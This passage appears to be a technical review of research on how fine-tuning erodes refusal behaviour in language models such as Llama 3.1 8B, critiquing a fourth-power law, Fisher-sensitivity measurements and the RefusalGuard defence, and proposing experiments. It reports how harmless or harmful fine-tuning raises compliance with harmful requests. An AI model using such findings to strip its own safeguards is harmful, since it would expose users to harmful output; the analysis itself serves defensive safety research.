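For a single prompt with two replies and an exactly perpendicular start, the fourth power does follow. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, the log-odds change by

Δf ≈ ½t²(∇f·Ag + gᵀHg),

and the safety loss is approximately ½p(1 − p)(Δf)². The first term in the brackets comes from the turning of the fine-tuning gradient. The second comes from curvature in the refusal log-odds themselves, which γ does not include. If the two terms have opposite signs they can cancel, so curvature coupling alone does not make a loss of safety inevitable, as the paper claims.

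The sensitive directions may also rotate during training. The paper calls the effect of this rotation a lower-order correction, but its appendix subtracts a term proportional to t² from the displacement. The drift also grows as t², so the law holds only if the coupling has a larger effect than the rotation.

Results from Guo and colleagues limit how late in training the fourth-power law could apply. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 71.2% after training on 5,000. The second run had 50 times as many updates, so the law would have multiplied the safety loss by 6.25 million. Compliance and KL divergence are different measures, but any rapid growth in compliance must have ended within the first run's 25 updates.

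Even a steep rise in KL divergence would not show that the gradient had changed direction. Suppose a model starts with a 99.9% probability of refusing, and its refusal log-odds fall by exactly 1 per unit of time.

| Time | Refusal log-odds | Refusal probability | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 99.7% | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 99.3% | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 94.8% | 0.048 |
| 8 | −1.1 | 25.1% | 1.37 |

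Each time the time doubles, the divergence grows, first by a factor of about 6, then 11, then 28, even though the log-odds fall linearly. A clearer test would track the log-odds. Their change should quadruple with each doubling of the time if the gradient started perpendicular, but only double if it overlapped from the start.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and whether weight changes along those directions accompany harmful behaviour. They did not measure the coupling γ or plot safety loss against training time.

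For the first test, they computed gradients on 100 safe replies and compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions by random projection. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell steeply. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this drop was unavoidable. The decline among those 100 is better evidence of low rank.

For the second test, they fine-tuned the same two models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each weight matrix. When they trained all the weights, explicitly harmful data and bad financial or medical advice produced higher scores than ordinary data. But the score did not clearly distinguish ordinary data from the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected, and it had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA.

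Computing the overlap score requires the weight change, so someone must first fine-tune the model, although the paper presents the score as a way to assess risk from the dataset and the Fisher matrix alone. The score also grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a dataset can score highly just by moving them further. And because the score uses only the total change, it cannot show whether the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions at the start or turned towards them later.

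Curvature coupling depends only on the vector Ag, so we can estimate it without computing the whole matrix A, which would take too much computation. We can approximate Ag by computing the gradient at the starting weights and again after a tiny step εg, then dividing the difference by ε. The team considers the second-order calculation too computationally demanding, but this approximation would let them check the paper's central assumption on the models they already use.

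The outcomes also varied between models. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score stayed at 1.10 after training on either maths or dialogue summaries. The LoRA results contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

### Fisher sensitivity before and after fine-tuning

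Guo and colleagues measured how the Fisher matrix changes. For each weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, they computed gradients of the log-probability of a refusal on 100 harmful prompts. They called the largest eigenvalue of the resulting Fisher matrix its sharpness. They also measured sharpness for correct answers to science questions.

Before extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue for refusal accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science. The extra training reduced the sharpness for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. When the team fine-tuned the resulting model on 100 harmless examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The team concludes that refusal depends on a fragile route from the model's representation of harm to its output,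 and that fine-tuning disrupts this route.

A change in the probability of refusal, p, can also change sharpness. With two possible replies, the gradient of the log-probability of refusing is (1 − p)∇f, where f is the log-odds of refusing, so the measured Fisher matrix is proportional to (1 − p)². Raising p from 50% to 95% shrinks the matrix a hundredfold even if ∇f stays the same, and lowering p from 95% to 83% enlarges it about elevenfold. Weaker refusal could therefore have partly caused the sharper output layer, rather than resulted from it.

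The difference between layers is harder to explain by the factor (1 − p)², because for any one prompt that factor is the same for every layer. Sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose in the last, so ∇f probably changed too, unless different prompts dominated the average before and after fine-tuning.

The team also copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the activation after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original gap between the refusal and compliance scores, which they take as evidence that the last layer causes the failure. But that activation contains the contributions of every earlier layer, and only normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it, so replacing it should restore nearly the whole gap wherever the damage occurred. Replacing only the last layer's own contribution would be more informative.

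Two results give better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought compliance back to 0%. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase, which doesn't change the weights, reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one safety-trained version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other.

These fine-tuning runs may also change the model too much for a first-order expansion to hold. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, accuracy barely changed and the model complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests, although compliance reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

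### Keeping activations inside the original geometry

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked refusal directions in activation space during fine-tuning. They extracted a cone of refusal directions from the original Llama 3.1 8B, then measured the fraction of the fine-tuning gradient with respect to the activations that lay in the cone's span, which they call interference. The first two columns of results come from harmful fine-tuning without protection, and the last two from the same method with a penalty that protects the cone.

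| Checkpoint | Interference | Harmful compliance | Interference, with penalty | Harmful compliance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 7% | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 11% | 0.14 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.24 | 17% | 0.15 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 23% | 0.17 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 41% | 0.20 | 12% |

Interference nearly quadrupled without the penalty, so the gradient turned towards the refusal directions, but it already overlapped with them at the start. The cone in this analysis has four dimensions and the activations have 4,096, so a random direction would typically have an interference of about 0.03. Compliance rose steadily, without the burst of growth expected from a fourth-power law, but that law does not strictly apply to a run that starts with this much overlap.

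Interference also describes only the direction in which the loss pushes an activation, and training may move the activation in a different direction, as in Labunets's analysis.

To protect refusal, Asif and Amiri freeze the model's weights and train small edits to its activations instead. They add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (squared length of the edit's component in the space spanned by the original cone).

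The penalty applies to the whole edit throughout training, so it still works if the gradient later turns towards the cone. With λ = 0, harmful compliance ended at 41% and the average score on ordinary tasks was 0.781. With λ = 0.1, compliance ended at 12% and the task score was 0.772. With λ = 0.5, compliance stayed at its original 7%, but the task score fell to 0.749.

RefusalGuard also worked with harmless training data. After Llama trained on maths, medical questions or general instructions, it complied with 33–40% of harmful requests under LoRA but only 4–6% under RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the new tasks was about 2 percentage points lower with RefusalGuard. Besides adding a penalty, RefusalGuard edits the model's activations, whereas LoRA changes its weights, so the results for different values of λ are better evidence that the penalty itself helps.

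Springer and colleagues warn that avoiding a fixed set of sensitive directions protects a model only temporarily, because those directions change during training. RefusalGuard's success with a fixed cone is consistent with this warning because its weights are frozen, so the later layers respond to refusal directions much as they did before. Ordinary fine-tuning can change that response.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

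A forecast that refusal will survive fine-tuning can fail because researchers estimated the sensitive directions badly, the fine-tuning gradient changed direction, or the kernel changed. If the estimate was bad, the update was never perpendicular to the sensitive directions. This can happen if a sample of 100 prompts misses important directions, if random projection adds noise, or if researchers use the plain gradient to predict an Adam update.

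The gradient can turn even when the kernel stays constant. Suppose a model trains on two examples with a squared loss. Training on the first raises the refusal log-odds and training on the second lowers them, and at the start the two effects cancel. If the model learns the first example ten times as fast, its error soon disappears and only the second example's push remains. With initial errors of 1 and kernel values of 1 and −1 with the harmful prompt, the refusal log-odds change at a rate of

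e^(−10t) − e^(−t).

The initial gradient predicts no change, but the total change by the end of training is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. This can happen even when the model is exactly linear in its weights throughout, because the curvature comes from the loss function. Kernel regression at the starting weights would predict the fall of 0.9, so curvature coupling is not evidence that a model has left the kernel regime.

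If the kernel changes, as it did in some of the fine-tuning runs on other tasks, even this calculation fails.

One experiment could distinguish the three causes. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmless data, saving the weights after each of the first few dozen updates, and record the refusal log-odds on held-out harmful prompts. They would also train the model's first-order expansion around the starting weights, using the same data in the same order and the same optimiser. This linearised model has a constant kernel.

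| Result | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The exact derivative of the log-odds along the first update predicts the fall, but the estimated sensitive directions do not | Bad estimate |
| The exact derivative is near zero, but the linearised model predicts the fall | Gradient turned with a constant kernel |
| The linearised model does not predict the fall | Kernel changed |

In the last case, researchers could multiply the actual weight change by the original refusal gradients. If the result matches the fall in log-odds, the gradients on the training data changed and moved the weights in an unexpected direction. If it doesn't match, the refusal gradients changed.

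A second pair of runs would test this by intervention. In the first run, researchers would compute the refusal gradients once, at the starting weights, and remove the component along them from every update. In the second, they would recompute the gradients before each update. If both runs preserved refusal, protecting a fixed set of directions would be enough, provided that researchers estimated those directions well. If only the second run did, the refusal gradients must have changed during training, and protecting the original directions would not be enough.
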